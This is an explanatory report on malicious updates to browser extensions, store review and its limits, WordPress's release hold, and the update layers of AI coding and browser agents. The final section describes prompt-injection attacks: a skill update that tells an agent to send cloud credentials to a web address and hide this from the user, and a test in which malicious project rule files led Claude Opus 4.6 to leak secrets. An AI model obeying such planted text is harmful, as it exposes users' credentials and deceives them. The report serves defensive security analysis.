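| Trust Wallet | 24 December 2025 | 25 December 2025 | 1 day |

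All ten hijacks ended within about a week, so a release delay should work better against hijacks than against sales. But the table leaves out publishers who hadn't yet reacted. Tuckner's list showed no fix or removal for eight of the 16 extensions from December 2024. Some of those malicious versions were only a day or two old when the list was made, but VPNCity's dated from 12 December. An honest publisher shortens the exposure only if they notice the hijack, and the developer of a free extension may have no security team and may rarely check the store account.

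Hijackers also have a reason to steal quickly, because they may lose access as soon as the publisher reads an email from the store. A buyer can leave an extension alone for months, as the new owner of the CapCut extension did, because nobody else can take back the release rights. The risk of discovery may be why the attacks on Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet both began on Christmas Eve, when fewer employees would be at work, although two cases could easily be a coincidence.

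## Publishers who wait, and code that takes remote instructions

Delayed activation means keeping a program harmless until it has many users and good ratings, then changing it to work against those users. A publisher who built an extension and still owns it can wait years to do this, whereas a thief may lose a stolen account within days and a buyer risks someone noticing the sale.

Some publishers also use remote instructions, which are code, settings or text that the program fetches from a server while it runs. The store reviews the package but not what the server sends later, so an extension's behaviour can change without a new version. An AI agent's behaviour can change in a similar way when its provider changes the underlying model. Publishers often combine remote instructions with delayed activation, but they can use either one alone.

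### ShadyPanda

In December 2025 Koi, a company that sells monitoring of extensions and other add-ons, described a group that used both waiting and code that takes remote instructions. Koi named the group ShadyPanda, traced its extensions back to 2018 and put its reach at 4.3 million Chrome and Edge users, based on installs.

The earliest abuse Koi describes dates from 2023, when the group had 145 wallpaper and productivity extensions in the two stores. If a user clicked through to eBay, Amazon or Booking.com, these extensions added a tracking code that earned the group a commission on purchases. In early 2024 another extension, Infinity V+, redirected searches and recorded what people typed into the search box, including typos they corrected before searching. The stores generally removed such extensions within weeks or months.

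Five other extensions lasted much longer. The group had uploaded three of them in 2018 and 2019, including Clean Master, a cache-clearing tool that reached more than 200,000 installs. They worked as advertised for years, and some earned Featured and Verified badges. In mid-2024, when the five had about 300,000 installs between them, an update added a backdoor, code that lets an outsider run new programs at will. Every hour, the backdoor contacted a server, downloaded JavaScript (the programming language of web pages and extensions) and ran it with the extension's full access to the browser.

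When Koi examined the backdoor, the downloaded code was recording every web address the user visited, along with an identifier that stayed the same across the user's devices. If someone opened the browser's developer tools to inspect the extension, the code switched to harmless behaviour. The operator could replace this code with more harmful code within the hour, whereas an ordinary update must pass store review and then wait for the browser's next check.

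Koi presents the whole history as a plan to build trust, collect users and then attack. That is possible, but buying an extension that already has 300,000 users would be faster than maintaining free ones for five years. The publisher may have changed its mind, or the extensions may have changed owners. Koi connects the campaigns through similar code signing, shared servers and the same methods of disguising code. These links suggest a common operator but are weak evidence of what anyone intended in 2018. The last stage looks planned, because the group added hidden tracking of installations before it released the backdoor.

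### What the 4.3 million figure includes

Only about 7% of the 4.3 million installs had the backdoor. The rest were of five Edge extensions that the same publisher launched around 2023. One of them, WeTab, which replaces the browser's new-tab page, had three million installs.

Koi called these five extensions a spyware operation, meaning they secretly collected information about their users. It found that WeTab recorded web addresses, searches, mouse clicks and scrolling, and sent the data to its own servers, to the Chinese company Baidu and to Google Analytics. Koi was less consistent about the other four, writing at one point that all five collected such data but later describing only two as comprehensive spyware. It warned that an update could add the backdoor to these extensions too, but did not report that this had happened.

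Microsoft told Infosecurity Magazine that it had removed from its Edge store all the extensions identified as malicious (*ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*). Google confirmed to Fox News that none of the listed extensions was live in the Chrome store. Neither statement covers browsers that already had the extensions. According to Koi, the backdoor was still in place in those browsers.

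Information Age reported that WeTab was still available for Chrome but no longer for Edge. Its publisher disputed Koi's findings and said that several internal checks had found no backdoor or malicious behaviour. Koi had not accused WeTab of containing the backdoor, so denying that does little to resolve the main dispute, which is over how much data WeTab collected and whether users had agreed to it.

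### ModHeader's inactive collector

ModHeader, the website-testing tool whose developer had earlier tried and dropped Infatica's code, came under suspicion again in July 2026. While responding to a security incident, the British security company Stripe OLT found that version 7.0.18 contained a complete system for collecting the names of the websites a user visits. Kelly, Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Exfiltration Capability Discovered in a Trusted, 900,000-User Chrome Web store Extension*, explain how it would have worked:

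1. Each time a browser tab changed, the code checked whether the current browser was on a list in the package.
2. If it was, the code would encrypt the site's domain name and add the visit to a count, for up to 1,000 domains.
3. About once a day, at a time that varied between users, it would upload the counts to a server at stanfordstudies.com, a domain unconnected to Stanford University.

The list of browser names was empty, so the code always stopped at the first step. To turn the collector on, the publisher only had to add a name to the list. Users would have seen no permission prompt, because ModHeader could already read every page. But the list was part of the package, so the publisher would have had to release a new version and get it through review. This is delayed activation without remote instructions. Reviewers would have had difficulty recognizing the significance of a change a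 few bytes long.

Kelly and colleagues call ModHeader a "supply-chain attack time bomb", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Programs often contain unused code, and staggering uploads is also a normal way to avoid overloading a server. Still, a tool for editing web requests has no obvious need for its users' browsing histories, and the publisher had promised not to collect user data under its advertising-supported plan.

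ModHeader was already doing some tracking. It reported each installation, update and removal to an advertising service and stored details of web requests on the user's computer. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension* (2026) reports no evidence that browsing histories had left users' computers.

Automated scanners had given ModHeader security scores as high as 95 out of 100. A scanner that runs an extension and watches its traffic can detect an upload only if one happens. Kelly and colleagues ruled out a counterfeit by matching the code to Google's signature.

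Microsoft removed the ModHeader extension on 3 July and Google removed it on 10 July, according to Gridinsoft's *ModHeader Malware Warning*. TechRadar reported that it had about 900,000 users on Chrome and 700,000 on Edge. Users complained in 2023 that ModHeader was inserting advertisements into search results. Some reports said the extension had changed owners, but Kelly and colleagues could not confirm a sale.

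An extension can also request permissions early for use in a later attack. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* (2026) describes a fake version of Google's Authenticator app that requested broad permissions it didn't need.

### AI Sidebar's return to the store

Some publishers wait after they are caught. AI Sidebar with DeepSeek AI was a working AI assistant for Chrome with more than 300,000 installs and a 4.6-star rating. In December 2025, the security company OX Security reported that the extension copied users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek and sent them to outside servers. Google removed it on 14 January 2026.

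The AI sidebar extension was back in the store within two weeks, according to Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026). The publisher had removed the code that copied conversations, and it kept releasing new versions through June. On 31 July, version 1.7.3.0 added 21 lines of code that open an affiliate link in a new tab after every update and when the user uninstalls the extension. The link leads to an AI video service that pays a 30% commission on subscriptions from referred customers. Netskope, which sells network security, saw no sign that the service knew about this.

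According to a comment in the code, the link "deliberately" doesn't open on installation. It opens after updates instead, which produces one referral per user for every release rather than one per user in total, and the publisher decides how often to release. The next version, released on 17 August, changed only the link.

Netskope first reported that the last clean version had been out for nearly two weeks, and concluded that the publisher had needed only that long to build a trustworthy history. A correction on 25 August undercuts that conclusion. The version had been out for about five and a half weeks, and the publisher had been releasing updates since shortly after the extension returned, roughly six months before the affiliate code appeared. Nobody knows whether a shorter wait would have worked.

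Netskope acknowledges that the affiliate link does little harm compared with stealing conversations. But people who had kept the extension after its removal were again receiving updates from the same publisher, and those updates could have contained anything that passed review. On 25 August the extension was still in the store with 200,000 users.

The affiliate link also goes through Bitly, a link-shortening service. The publisher could therefore change where it leads without releasing a new version, which makes the link a very simple form of remote instruction.

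### What Chrome's ban on remote code covers

Older Chrome extensions could load and run scripts from any web address. Google banned this under Manifest V3, the current version of its extension platform. According to Google's *Manifest V3*, the aim is for an extension to run only JavaScript that is in its package and subject to review.

Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* defines remotely hosted code as anything the browser executes that comes from outside the extension's own files. The definition covers JavaScript and WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. It does not cover data such as JSON, a text format often used for settings, or CSS, which controls how a page looks.

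Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3* adds that reviewers must be able to work out everything an extension does from the submitted code. An extension may load outside data, but the data must not contain any logic. Google gives three common violations:

- linking to a script outside the package
- fetching text from a server and running it as code, for example with JavaScript's eval() function
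- building an interpreter, a program that carries out commands written in some language, and feeding it complex commands from a server.

Without the third example, a publisher could evade the rule by calling the commands data. ShadyPanda's backdoor ran downloaded code through a 158-kilobyte JavaScript interpreter of this kind, and still reached users through the official stores.

Google allows a few exceptions. Script managers such as Tampermonkey let people add their own small programs to websites. The manager's publisher can't package code that users haven't written yet, so these extensions can run it through a special interface, but only if the user has turned on developer mode. Extensions that use Chrome's debugging interface can also run remote code, though Chrome shows a warning bar while they do, and closing the bar ends the session. Remote code may also run in isolated pages that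 can't use the extension's powers.

### Why remote settings can still steer an extension

Google explicitly allows an extension to fetch a settings file that turns features on or off, as long as the package contains all the logic for those features. This lets honest publishers test a new design on some of their users, or switch off a broken feature without waiting days for review.

The same code can be useful or harmful depending on its settings. For example, an extension might contain a function that replaces part of a web page with other text, with the page, the part and the text all specified in the settings. Those settings could make it remove the cookie notice on a news site or replace the login form on a bank's site with a fake one. A reviewer who sees only the package would see the same code in both cases.

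The sold extensions that LayerX investigated worked much like this. Every five minutes they fetched a settings file that listed which websites to target, which parts of the page to change and what to insert. Koi described a video downloader with 10,000 users that fetched new settings every three hours and altered Chrome's network rules, which can block or redirect web requests.

Some of this breaks Google's rule anyway. A file that supplies a script to insert contains logic, and Google may reject any extension whose full functionality its reviewers can't determine. A plain list of websites is harder to object to. Reviewers can test the settings that the server sends them, but the server can send harmless ones until the store approves the version, or send harmful ones only to the employees of a particular company. Pinning the extension to that version would keep its code the same, but the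 server could still change its behaviour.

Other operators ignore the ban. 7AI's *CRXfiltrate* (2026) identified 48 extensions for Chrome, Edge and Firefox that remove two security headers from websites, as QuickLens did. In tabs where the user is logged in, the extensions then run JavaScript chosen by a server.

### Redirected searches

An extension can also give a server control without fetching any code or settings, by changing the browser's default search engine to an address listed in the extension's manifest. Microsoft (2026) described an extension that used such an entry to send every search made from the address bar through an intermediary server. The extension's web domain resembled that of the AI search company Perplexity.

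In October 2026 John Tuckner, by then a researcher at Socket, reported the same kind of redirection on a much larger scale. *Searchjacked* (Tuckner, 2026) identified 319 extensions that sent searches through their operators' servers and collected referral payments from Yahoo and Bing. The extensions were installed an estimated 13.4 million times over a decade, according to *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users* (Arntz, 2026), but that figure does not show how many people were using them in October.

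Most of the 319 were unlisted, so they didn't appear in store searches and people needed a direct link to find them. The operators supplied those links through advertisements, including on Google's own network, for tools such as PDF converters and manual finders. Good ratings and a prominent place in the store therefore mattered less to these operators than to ShadyPanda.

The operators could see people's searches, including those about illness or debt, and many queries carried an identifier that could link one person's searches over time. The servers could also have sent people to fake login pages, though Tuckner found no evidence that they had. An operator could have started doing this by changing only the server, without updating the extension in the store.

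## How well store review catches malicious updates

Store review stops some malicious updates, but outsiders cannot tell what share. Google approved the altered Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet extensions, and these failures became public because users downloaded them. When a store blocks a malicious update before release, outsiders usually have nothing to find. Researchers have found that bad extensions that get into the Chrome store often stay there for months.

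### What Chrome's reviewers check

According to Google's *Check on your review status*, every new extension and update gets an automated review, but only some also get a manual review, especially those that request sensitive permissions. An update can therefore reach users without anyone having read its code.

Google says its reviewers have to verify that an extension needs each permission it requests and uses it appropriately. This takes longer if the extension can reach every website or contains a lot of code. Google bans obfuscation, or disguising code so that people can't easily follow it. It allows minification, which shortens code so that it loads faster but also makes it harder to read.

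Google rechecks published extensions from time to time, and may also do so after a user complaint or a violation in a newly submitted version. These rechecks give the store another chance to catch an extension that behaved well during its first review.

After the surge in submissions lengthened its reviews, Google limited new publishers to two extensions by default. Bay notes that existing publishers can keep all of theirs and that most requests for a higher limit get an immediate response. The limit may slow down someone who wants to publish many copies of the same extension, but it doesn't apply to updates, so it doesn't stop someone who steals or buys an extension already in the store from releasing a malicious update.

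Chrome's review also matters to users of Edge, Brave and Opera, which can install extensions from the Chrome store. Firefox has its own store. In *Botnet in the Browser*, Perrotta and Hao (2017) report that both stores approved test extensions with hidden attack functions, which the researchers withdrew before anyone else could download them. Because they submitted only one extension to each store, the test shows that review could fail but not how often it did, and both stores may have changed their checks since then.

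### What a badge attests

Google created the Featured badge to highlight high-quality extensions, but in August 2026 it announced that it would end the badge later that year. Bay says this is because Google's basic review standards have risen, so the badge no longer does much to distinguish one extension from the rest.

Google's evaluation for the badge also didn't cover later versions, a weakness that matters more for updates. Some of the ShadyPanda extensions had Featured and Verified badges before the group added its backdoor. Confirming a publisher's identity would not have solved this, since a malicious update can come from a known publisher's account.

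Google now wants users to rely on star ratings, which will give more weight to recent reviews. This should help after a bad update, because new complaints will count more than old praise. But users can only complain about what they notice, and ratings can be faked. In *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025) describe an AI email assistant with 26 users and a perfect rating, whose reviews they suspected were artificial.

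### How long bad extensions stay in the store

Moreno and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of Chrome's review. They checked the store every day from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected 902,532 versions of 366,617 extensions. They also collected the labels Google gives to extensions that have left the store, which show whether Google removed an extension for malware, a policy violation or a minor policy violation, or whether the developer withdrew it.

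By the end of the study, 52% of the extensions had left the store, and Google had taken down 79% of those. But Google was slow to act. The median time from the release of the offending version to its removal was 282 days for malware and 743 days for policy violations. Of all the extensions that Google took down, only 4% were gone within a week and 13% within a month, while 59% lasted more than a year.

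Some of these delays may be due to rule changes rather than missed violations. In June 2021, Google introduced a rule against publishing many similar extensions and gave wallpaper extensions as an example. A wallpaper extension from 2019 may have followed the rules for two years until Google added this one.

Google's malware labels are also inconsistent. Moreno and colleagues found two large groups of nearly identical wallpaper extensions in which Google had labelled some as malware and others as policy violations, though the researchers saw no meaningful difference in behaviour between them. These groups contain 1,077 (19%) of the 5,647 extensions labelled as malware. The 282-day median is therefore partly based on wallpaper extensions that may have been no worse than those Google labelled as policy violations.

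The study's biggest limitation for judging updates is that it bases lifetimes on the latest version of each extension. If a thief hijacked an extension for a day and its publisher then released a clean version, the extension would look like any other still in the store. The study is good evidence about extensions that were bad when Google removed them, but it would miss most short hijacks in which an honest publisher regained control.

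### The 17,021 suspected violators

Moreno and colleagues also looked for violators that Google might have missed. They built a tool called SimExt, which works in three steps:

1. It records the settings in an extension's manifest and the browser functions that its code calls.
2. A language model turns this record into a list of 768 numbers, so that extensions with similar records get similar numbers.
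3. A clustering program puts extensions with similar numbers into groups.

If Google had taken down at least one extension in a group, the researchers treated the others as suspects. They found 6,444 such groups, containing 100,957 extensions. Google had taken down 72,699 of these, developers had withdrawn 11,237, and 17,021 were still in the store.

About 86% of the extensions in these groups came out later than the first similar one that Google took down, so comparing new submissions with past removals looks like an obvious improvement. Google's policy is to suspend publishers for repeated violations, but the researchers also found 663 publishers who still had a suspect extension in the store after Google had taken down several of theirs.

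The figure of 17,021 is an estimate and is probably too high. In a test on 220 pairs of extensions, SimExt correctly classified 83.2% of the pairs as similar or not similar. Similarity also doesn't prove a violation. About 2,400 extensions in the 65 largest groups were still published. By my count from the paper's figures, 1,527 of them were kiosk apps, old Chrome apps, repackaged Android apps or extensions that swap words on web pages, which the researchers said were difficult to classify without more manual work.

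Extensions that replace the new-tab page made up 83% of those in the 65 groups. The groups hold about 44,000 of the 100,957 extensions, so the share may differ in the rest. Still, much of the study is about mass-produced extensions rather than carefully disguised theft. Searching for copies would also do little to detect a hijack, because the altered version of a well-known extension mostly resembles the genuine one.

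### Whether antivirus products can fill the gap

Moreno and colleagues looked up the 5,647 malware-labelled extensions in VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. VirusTotal had no record of 5,377 of them, or 95%. Antivirus products had flagged only 83, or about 1%.

The 1% figure understates the products' performance, because they had never been given most of the files. Of the 270 extensions that VirusTotal did have, 31% were flagged by at least one product, which is still a poor result. For a company deciding whether to allow an extension, a VirusTotal search that returns no warnings is very weak evidence of safety, because probably nobody has submitted the file.

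The researchers then inspected 90 of the unknown extensions, each with at least 100,000 installs. They couldn't find a clear reason for the malware label on 29 of them. Twelve others downloaded a disguised script that sent every web address a user visited to a server if the user was in the United States. A reviewer testing these extensions from another country would not have seen this.

### Newer figures from AI extensions

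Moreno's data end in March 2024, so they can't show whether Google's review has improved since then. Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 5,551 Chrome extensions released between 1 January and 15 September 2025 that had AI-related words in their names or descriptions. They combined automated signals, such as contact with suspicious web domains, with manual checks, and found 154 malicious extensions that nobody had reported before.

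These 154 extensions made up 2.8% of the sample, and all of them had got into the store. Seetharam and colleagues then added 187 extensions from earlier public reports, for a total of 341. Only 29 of the 341 had a generative AI theme, so the total is not a count of malicious AI extensions. Other researchers had already reported most of those 29.

Some of the judgements are also open to dispute. Supersonic AI, the email assistant with 26 users, sent the text of emails to its own server when the user asked for a reply, and also when the user opened an email, to summarise it. Seetharam and colleagues call this data theft. Sending someone's password-reset code to an unknown company is dangerous, but an email assistant that runs its language model on a server has to send emails to that server. The researchers don't show that anyone misused the emails.

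A clear example of a malicious update is DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant, an extension that imitated the real DeepSeek service and had about 350 installs. Its first two versions were harmless. A later one added the address of the attackers' server and obfuscated the whole 8,000-line background script in a new way. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have seen changes almost everywhere, making the new address hard to find. Google's ban on obfuscation should have been a reason to reject the update even if nobody found the address. Another extension from the same campaign stayed in the store for about three months.

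*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) is an academic study that also covers extensions with security flaws. Seetharam and colleagues cite it as evidence that malicious extensions and policy violations can stay in the store for a long time. This agrees with Moreno's results, but both studies looked at the same store in overlapping years, so their agreement provides little evidence about Edge or Firefox.

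### Why these figures give no catch rate

A store's catch rate is the share of malicious submissions it blocks before release. Moreno and colleagues could see only published extensions, so they had no count of blocked submissions and could not calculate a catch rate.

The missing number of blocked submissions could completely change the conclusion. Assuming the 5,647 malware-labelled extensions are the only malicious ones that got through, Google's catch rate would be 8% if it had blocked 500 others before release and 99% if it had blocked 500,000. Both blocked totals are invented, and the published data are compatible with either.

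The Chrome store's delays in removing malicious extensions don't show how well its review catches them. A store could block nearly all malicious extensions at submission and still take 282 days to remove the few it missed, since those would be the best disguised.

Perrotta and Hao cite a 2015 paper by Google researchers that reported a best detection rate of 96.5%. Even Google can only measure such a rate against malicious extensions that somebody eventually identified, so the true rate may have been lower. The figure is also more than ten years old, and it covers malicious extensions in general, not malicious updates to legitimate ones.

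### The cost of false alarms

A store could catch more malicious updates by flagging anything slightly suspicious. But nearly all updates are legitimate, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose a store receives 100,000 updates, 50 of them malicious, and its check catches 90% of the malicious updates but wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. The check will catch 45 malicious updates, miss 5, and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one in 23 flagged updates will be malicious. If a person needs half an hour to examine each flagged update, finding those 45 will take about 520 hours.

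The table compares this check with a more cautious one and a more aggressive one. All the rates are invented.

| Malicious updates caught | Honest updates wrongly flagged | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 35 | 15 | about 100 | 26% |
| 90% | 1% | 45 | 5 | about 1,000 | 4% |
| 98% | 5% | 49 | 1 | about 5,000 | 1% |

Going from the middle row to the last catches four more malicious updates but also raises 4,000 more false alarms. This may be worthwhile if each of those four would have reached a million people. However, some of the wrongly flagged updates will be urgent security fixes, and users stay exposed while those fixes wait for a reviewer. Tired reviewers may also start to approve flagged updates without looking closely, which would lower the real catch rate.

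The same check's alarms would be much more reliable in a group of submissions with more malware. Google researchers identified nearly 10% of Chrome extensions as malicious between 2012 and 2015, according to Perrotta and Hao. If 10,000 of the 100,000 submissions were malicious, the check in the middle row would catch 9,000 and raise 900 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms would be correct. Stores therefore have good reason to be more suspicious of new publishers than of established ones. This also explains why a hijacked or purchased extension is so useful to an attacker, because its updates are grouped with those of established publishers, almost all of whom are honest.

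### How WordPress stopped six backdoored plugins

WordPress is free software for running websites, and site owners can add features with plugins from a central directory, WordPress.org. According to WordPress's *Protect The Shire* (2026), people reviewed each plugin when its developer first submitted it, but the directory then distributed every update as soon as the developer released it. In June 2026, WordPress began holding each release for up to 24 hours before distributing it. The hold is now six hours.

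While WordPress holds a plugin release, several AI models and a malware scanner called Jetpack Scan examine what has changed, and WordPress combines their results into a risk score. *Automated security review for plugin releases* (Perez, 2026) describes a case from 28 July, when someone added a backdoor to a plugin with around 20,000 active installations. The automated review gave the release a high score but could not block it. Wordfence, a WordPress security company, alerted the plugin team, which closed the plugin 26 minutes later, while the release was still on hold. Since September, WordPress has automatically blocked releases with high scores.

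The next known test came late on Sunday 22 November, when someone used the publisher account of WP Connect, a French developer, to submit nine malicious versions of six plugins in just over an hour, according to Lazzaroni (2026), in *WP Connect*. Each contained a backdoor that could also steal the site's password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords). The Hacker News' *WordPress Blocks Six Backdoored WP Connect Plugins Before Malicious Releases Go Live* (2026) reports that the hold kept the malicious versions from reaching the more than 3,600 sites where the plugins were installed.

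It isn't clear who or what detected the attack first. Lazzaroni credits WordPress's own checks, but adds that Wordfence's monitoring flagged several of the plugins and that WP Connect itself reportedly told WordPress about the compromise. In any case, the hold gave them all time to act before any site installed the update.

Google also reviews Chrome extensions before release and has still approved hijacked ones, so waiting can't be the whole explanation. One difference is that WordPress developers put their code in a public repository, so outside researchers can read an update during the hold, as Wordfence apparently did in July. Researchers normally can't see a new version of a Chrome extension until users can download it.

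The WP Connect attack was also fairly easy to spot. The attacker added a new file with the same name to the plugins, and the file ran code from an outside server. One plugin received four new versions in less than half an hour. A tiny change, like the one that would switch on ModHeader's inactive collector, would be much harder to spot.

Perez writes that comparing the results of several tools keeps false positives low, "but not zero", and gives no rate. WordPress counted over 3,000 commits, or saved code changes, to its plugin repository on one day in June. If each were a release and the system wrongly blocked 1% of them, it would block about 30 honest releases a day. If the system instead blocked only releases that two tools both flagged, and each tool wrongly flagged 1% of honest releases independently of the other, it would block only one honest release in 10,000. But if each tool caught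 90% of malicious releases, again independently, the system would block only 81% of them. AI models may make similar mistakes, so the real reduction in false positives is probably smaller.

When a release is blocked, WordPress's *Automated Security Review* recommends fixing the problem and submitting a new version as the fastest solution. If the code was harmless, the developer must either appeal to a busy team or rewrite the code until it passes. Meanwhile, sites keep the previous version.

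The hold also covers only updates that go through WordPress.org, so it can't stop an update that a company sends from its own servers. In April 2026 attackers broke into the update system of Nextend, which makes the plugin Smart Slider 3 Pro, and sent out a malicious version that was available for about six hours, according to The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them*.

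### What removal does to installed copies

When a store removes an extension, people can no longer install it, but it may continue to run in browsers that already have it. In Chrome, this depends on how serious Google considers the violation.

| Google's action | New installations | Existing installations | What users are told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects an update | Previous version still available | Keep working | Nothing |
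| Warns the publisher | Still available, usually for 7 to 30 days | Keep working | Nothing |
| Takes the extension down | Not available | Keep working for several weeks, then Chrome disables them if the publisher hasn't fixed the violation | Told when Chrome disables the extension, and can turn it back on |
| Removes the extension as malware | Not available | Chrome disables them permanently | Told that the extension contained malware |

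News reports often say only that Google "removed" an extension, which could mean either of the last two rows. AI Sidebar, the assistant that copied users' conversations, was back in the store within two weeks of its removal. Chrome probably would not have disabled it that soon after an ordinary takedown, so many users may never have learned that anything had happened.

Moreno and colleagues found in 2024 that Chrome did not disable installed copies of an extension if its developer withdrew it before Google labelled it as malware. They recommended that Google label recently withdrawn extensions too. Otherwise, an operator who expects to be caught can withdraw an extension and keep its existing users, although they give up new ones.

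Removal from one store also doesn't remove an extension from another, as the Edge version of Enable Right Click & Copy showed.

WordPress can block one version of a plugin, which leaves the plugin in the directory, or close the plugin, which stops all downloads. Neither step cleans a site that has already run a malicious version. The backdoor in the WP Connect plugins could have installed extra files and scheduled tasks that would stay on the server after the owner deleted the plugin. For the 30 purchased plugins, The Next Web reported that a full clean-up required inspecting one of the site's main settings files by hand, which many small businesses would not know how to do.

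Disabling a browser extension usually stops its code, but it can't recover a password the extension has already sent. An AI agent with command-line access is closer to the WordPress case, because a malicious version could leave programs elsewhere on the computer that keep running after the user removes the agent.

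## What can be updated in an AI agent, and by whom

An AI agent has more changeable parts than a browser extension, and the agent's publisher doesn't control all of them. Changes to plugins, tool servers or the language model can each alter what the agent does, sometimes without an update to the program on the user's computer.

### The layers of a coding agent and a browser agent

Claude Code and the ChatGPT extension for Chrome, which lets OpenAI's assistant work alongside the user in the browser, depend on roughly the same layers:

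- the program that the user installs
- its dependencies, the libraries of outside code that the program uses
- plugins and skills
- tool servers, along with the text that describes their tools
- prompts and settings on the provider's servers, which can include the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request
- the model, which normally runs on the provider's computers.

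| Layer | Who can change it | What the user sees | Can the user fix a version? | Access the change inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: program | Anthropic | No prompt by default; the new version runs from the next launch | Yes | Whatever the user's account can reach on the computer |
| Claude Code: dependencies | Library developers, through Anthropic's next release | Same as for the program | Only by fixing the program | Same as the program |
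| Claude Code: plugins and skills | The plugin's publisher or the marketplace owner | A notice after an automatic update | Usually, by leaving updates off | The user's own privileges |
| Claude Code: remote tool servers | The server's operator | Often nothing | No | Accounts connected to the server, plus influence over the agent's other tools |
| Claude Code: provider-side settings | Anthropic | Often nothing | Rarely | Everything the agent can do |
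| Claude Code: model | Anthropic | Usually an announcement for a new named model | Often, until Anthropic retires that model | Everything the agent can do |
| ChatGPT extension: program and dependencies | OpenAI, through the Chrome Web Store | A prompt only if there is a new permission warning | In practice, only an administrator can | Pages and logged-in accounts the extension can reach |
| ChatGPT plugins, skills and tool servers, where the extension supports them | Their developers or a workspace administrator | Often nothing | Only in part | Accounts the user or administrator has connected |
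| ChatGPT extension: provider-side prompts and model | OpenAI | Sometimes an announcement | Rarely | Everything the agent can do |

Users have the most control over the program and the least over the provider's prompts and settings, although a change to either could redirect the whole agent. A plugin or tool server on the user's computer may also download its own libraries when it starts, so new library code can reach the computer without a release from Anthropic or the plugin's publisher.

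Users can stay on a fixed version only while the provider supports it. In July 2026 OpenAI gave users of Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, about 30 days' notice that the browser would stop working on 9 August. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed them to its desktop app and its Chrome extension. Users who chose the extension also moved to an update channel that Google runs.

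### Default update settings

Claude Code's native installation follows the "latest" channel by default, which delivers each release as soon as it comes out. According to Anthropic, the alternative "stable" channel is typically about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. To stay on one version, a user can install it by number and turn updates off. Installations through package managers such as Homebrew don't update themselves by default.

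Claude Code has separate update rules for plugins. According to Anthropic, it automatically updates those from Anthropic's official marketplaces but leaves automatic updates off for third-party marketplaces. After an update, the user gets a notice to reload the plugins. If the user ignores it, the new versions still load at the next launch, without the user being asked for consent.

Anthropic also has a community marketplace, whose catalogue pins each plugin to one exact saved version of its code. So the software company Red Hat is too broad in saying that Claude Code plugin updates have no version pinning. Whoever maintains a catalogue can still change the version it points to.

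Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, checks for a newer version at startup, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. It appears to offer the update to the user instead of installing it silently. Control over plugin updates can be stricter or looser, depending on how the marketplace lists the plugin. OpenAI's *Package your plugin* explains that a marketplace entry can point to a fixed version of the code, a range of version numbers, or a branch, which is a line of development whose contents change whenever someone adds to it.

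Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's *Update Access* describes three update channels. Everyone starts on the channel with tested releases, which is the only one available to team users. Cursor updates automatically unless the user changes the mode. A reply in the forum thread *Can we get an option for preventing auto-updates?* gives two alternatives: Cursor can notify the user of an update without installing it, or automatic updates can be turned off.

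Cursor's update mode doesn't cover extensions that people add to the editor, according to a reply in *extensions.autoUpdate setting not available via MDM*. A company that stops Cursor from updating could still receive new extension code unless it also changes a separate setting.

The ChatGPT extension updates through Chrome, in the same way as any other extension.

Organisations can also turn on automatic updates for their staff. Administrators of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, can do this for a whole plugin marketplace, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support autoUpdate for plugin marketplaces* (2026). OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a similar arrangement, in which an administrator imports a marketplace from a GitHub repository, syncs it daily and can install its plugins for every eligible member.

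This saves work, but it also gives the repository's owner a fast route into the company. An attacker who took over the repository might reach every member within about a day. The attacker still couldn't use accounts that nobody had connected, because installing a plugin doesn't authorise its apps.

### How an agent update differs from an extension update

A malicious extension update has to contain harmful code or settings, but a malicious skill can do harm with ordinary sentences, because the model follows them. Red Hat gives the example of a skill that checks a project's configuration file. In the altered version, an added paragraph tells the agent to also read the user's cloud credentials and send them to a web address. The paragraph claims that this makes the check more accurate and says there is no need to mention it to the user.

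A code scanner may find nothing wrong with that paragraph. Some attacks combine text and code, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) argues that defences designed for only one leave a gap. A language model can check prose as well as code, although it can also miss things or be misled by the same wording, so Red Hat seems to overstate the problem when it calls skill text the one part of a plugin with no automated defence.

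Text can also reach the model through a legitimate plugin. Red Hat reports that Pluto Security tested Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace that read rule files from the user's project folder. The researchers wrote five malicious rules that looked like normal project conventions, and all five caused Claude Opus 4.6 to leak secrets. Anthropic closed the report, reasoning that this behaviour was intended because users had already agreed to trust the folder.

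People can also hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. *SkillGate* (2026) points out that a skill is more persistent, since it stays installed and the agent can load it again. One paragraph added to a skill in an update could therefore affect the user's work for months.

Coding agents also use the user's own credentials and command line. Developers often keep passwords for cloud services in environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit when they start. In Codex, commands inherit all of these variables by default, including those with "KEY", "SECRET" or "TOKEN" in their names, according to OpenAI's *示例配置* ("sample configuration"). A command run by a coding agent may therefore have the passwords as soon as it starts, while a browser extension that steals passwords usually has to wait for the user to log in somewhere.

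Finally, an agent may act when nobody is watching. ChatGPT can run tasks on a schedule or when something happens, such as a colleague editing a document, and it uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant. Extension code also runs unattended, but it can only follow the steps its author wrote, whereas an agent with a vague instruction to "find the login details" can search through folders and try another approach if the first fails.

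### How a tool description can change after approval

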